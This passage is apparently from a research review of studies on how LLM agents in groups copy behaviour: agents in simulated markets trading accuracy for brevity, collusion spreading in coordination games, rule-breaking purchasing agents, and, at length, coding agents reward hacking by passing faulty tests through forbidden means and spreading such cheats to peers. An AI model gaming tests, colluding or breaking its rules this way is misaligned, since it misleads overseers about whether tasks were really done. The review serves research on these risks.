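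The advice also accumulated useless details. By the tenth generation, one Claude strategy had the agent give more in the last 14% of rounds, although no agent knew how many rounds there would be.

Donors were also given the option to punish, by spending some of their own units to take twice as many from the recipient. Claude societies became richer with this option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of their encounters and became much poorer.

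*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the design for relying on a central record of everyone's behaviour and for using a game with a fixed end, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The central record makes the result less applicable to agents that have to find out about strangers for themselves. The fixed end matters less for agents that do not know when it will come.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) later tested newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, though not on the donation game. It simulated users who see how much other users' agents earn and switch to the more successful set-ups. The agents played a public goods game, a shared resource game and a game in which a group must avert a common loss. In large groups, selfish set-ups came to dominate all three games and everyone earned little. In groups of four,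 cooperation partly recovered in the first two games but not in the third. The simulated users chose set-ups only by payoff, whereas real users might stay with a familiar product.

### Copying without anyone choosing to copy

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran the control that the donation experiment lacked. Their 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know they were earning money.

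Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, had the same model rewrite its instructions "with variation", and gave the new version to a new agent.

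The control had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and altered copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
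| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Where errors cost money, an agent broke even at 80% accuracy. It lost an average of 215 per round at 37% accuracy and gained 70 at 94%. The surviving instructions told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. Where tokens cost money, an agent lost money if it wrote more than 100 tokens, and the average loss fell from 209 to 60 per round. The surviving instructions there included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

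Copying the brevity of profitable agents also spread their mistakes, even though nothing in the second market rewarded wrong answers. The model usually needs to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right, so agents that wrote less were also less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82.

Part of the improvement in the first market may not have come from selection. In the control, which had no selection, repeated rewriting tended to make the instructions more elaborate, and accuracy rose to 67%, although with ten runs this rise could be chance. Accuracy in the first market still ended significantly higher than in the control. In the second market it ended far lower than in the control, so selection must have overcome any tendency of the rewriting to make agents more careful.

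These agents did not compete for customers, so one agent's success did not reduce another's. Copying raised their profits in both markets. Customers in the second market would be worse off, since they would get a right answer one time in ten. Real customers often check the work they pay for, and Pilgrim and colleagues note that poor performers would probably do worse when customers check.

Copying also reduced variety here. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from the same one of the original 20. This never happened without selection.

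### Joining when others have gained

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), success depended on how many agents did the same thing. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to "collude", a word the paper uses more loosely than economists do. In one case it meant sharing information instead of keeping it. Each colluder's capital was multiplied by 1.2 if enough agents colluded and by 0.8 if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. The number needed was 2, 4, 6 or 8. After each round, every agent saw what all the others had done and the results.

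An agent gains on average by colluding if it thinks the chance of reaching the required number is better than even. As in other coordination games, early successes can therefore move a group toward collusion, and early failures can move it away. Collusion grew from round to round when the required number was 2 or 4, but declined when it was 6 or 8, often nearly disappearing by the third round.

Han and colleagues also trained some of the agents beforehand not to collude, using two standard methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, and the second rewards it for good answers. With a threshold of 4, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% after the first method and 35.7% after the second. These percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 choices, the number eight agents would make across the paper's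 seven scenarios, so the samples were small.

The effect of training wore off as the agents saw collusion succeed. At a collusion rate of 35.7%, about three agents in a group of eight collude, one fewer than needed for collusion to succeed. But groups varied. In one run with agents trained by the second method, five colluded in the first round and gained, then seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third.

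Agents would mostly behave this way whether they copied the most successful agents or forecast the others' choices. After a success, colluders have earned more than the rest, so an imitator joins, and so does a forecaster that expects the others to repeat their choices. After a failure, both usually stay out. The two rules differ when the group falls exactly one short. If three agents collude and four are needed, an imitator sees that colluders lost money and stays out, while a forecaster sees that one more colluder would be enough and joins. Han and colleagues do not report such cases separately. Some agents' written reasoning referred to what the others were probably thinking, which suggests forecasting.

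Agents can also drift away from their training without other agents to copy. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, single agents could solve mathematics problems either directly or with a coding tool, which cost more but gave more accurate answers. They worked on several easy problems that did not require the tool, then on hard ones. Agents trained with the second method used the tool on 57% of hard problems when they had seen no easy ones first, and on 17% after five rounds of easy ones. People in public goods games likewise learn to contribute less just by seeing their own payoffs.

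### Copying a cheat

Automated tests often check the programs that AI agents write. "Reward hacking" means passing such a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether agents copy this behaviour from one another. Each problem included one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by forbidden means.

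Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which listed the programs that teammates had submitted in the previous round and labelled each one accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

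A third of the team agents had already cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Cheating carried over to new problems if the agent stayed in the same conversation. After an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second one with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat before. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% baseline.

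Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest programs of six neighbours without any labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

Copying does not explain all of this gap. On one of the two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, or about 21 of the 191 agents in each network that Vaid had not planted. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these agents cannot have copied it. In a separate experiment, agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, but never when the file was empty. Seeing honest work fail can therefore start the cheating, which then spreads. Cheating also depended on the problem, since no agent cheated in 3,055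 attempts at the other problem.

Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the messages. In teams of seven with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. But once the shared file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A similar warning written in the shared file had almost no effect.

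Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never copied an accepted cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one.

### Success, approval or a method that works?

An agent might copy a cheat because it succeeded, because the label suggests that the team allows it, or because it shows a way to pass. The accepted label confounds the first two, since it marks both success and approval. Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna varied what agents could see:

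| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and no statement of what counts as accepted | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, but the statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with neither label nor statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat with the label | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat with the statement | 74 of 84 (88%) |
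| The cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The statement increased cheating without showing anyone how to cheat, so a sign of approval can have an effect by itself. The example of cheating increased it even more without any sign of approval, so examples also have an effect. Small differences between the rows are unreliable because the rows come from several experiments.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the file labelled it rejected. Agents following imitate-if-better or imitate-the-best would have ignored it, because a rejected cheat earned no more than an honest program that failed. When Vaid had another AI agent review the submissions, the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the result still cheated. Adding a line that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

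A rejected cheat can still be useful to an agent that wants to pass. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they could check that the method worked even if it was labelled as rejected. But this doesn't easily explain why only 12 of 60 single agents cheated when Vaid gave them a working cheat with no author, compared with 4 of 60 without it. Telling them that an accepted teammate had written it made no difference. Agents also copied cheats written by real agents far more often than ones written by the experimenters, so the form of the example seems to matter as well as whether it works.

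Vaid favours approval as the main explanation, partly because agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, so the experiments with labels are better evidence. Adding a note that the test was faulty, which makes passing it a poor sign of approval, cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little support for the approval explanation.

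*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as others. Breaking this rule takes no skill, so the agents had no method to learn from a peer, and news about one could change only what they thought was normal or likely to happen. When the agents learned that a peer company had been fined, compliance under a weakly enforced rule rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. Compliance rose even though the news also told them that a peer had broken the rule, so these agents weren't simply copying peers. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was significant in only two models.

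Consequences seem to matter more to agents that already know how to break a rule. In Vaid's experiments, a rejected cheat showed agents that cheating could have bad consequences but also showed them a way to pass, which may be why the rejection did so little to prevent cheating.

Models differ a great deal, and other studies rank them differently. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then gave those models' passing programs to other models as examples for new tasks. One kind of cheat resembled ordinary supporting code, and the other looked out of place. The table shows how often models cheated after seeing five examples.

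| Model | Cheat that resembled ordinary code | Cheat that looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Here an OpenAI model hardly copied at all and a Claude model copied readily, the reverse of Vaid's result. The two results may not conflict, though, because the studies tested different models. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Claude Opus 4.7, so Vaid's finding for Opus 5.5 may be due to the later version. Results from first attempts can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 failed a task, saw the error messages and tried again, it cheated in 14.5% of these cases after three examples and in 24.9% after ten.

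Hu and colleagues add that a model may fail to copy a cheat simply because it cannot carry it out, in which case the failure is not evidence about its willingness. Vaid considers inability an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 5.5, since the model identified the faulty test every time.

Agents are much less likely to copy cheating when an honest method also works. Hu and colleagues had one agent write a final program after seeing four candidates, one of which came from a cheating agent. The final program was almost never a cheat if an honest candidate had also passed the test, but it often was if none had. In Vaid's experiments no honest program could pass, so they show how agents behave when cheating is the only way to succeed.

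The same effect appears in Hu and colleagues' condition for a cheat to spread. Suppose each agent sees k programs that passed, and a small share x of all passing programs are cheats. An agent then sees a cheat with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after seeing one, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly. The share of cheats among the next passing programs is about kxθ/u, so cheating grows if

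kθ/u > 1.

If agents each see five examples and have a 10% chance of copying any cheat they see, the share of cheats falls from 4% to 2.5% when agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, but rises to 5% when they solve 40%. Hu and colleagues saw cheating persist mainly on hard tasks, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased after the original cheater had left. Agents in those chains had begun adding comments that justified the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent.
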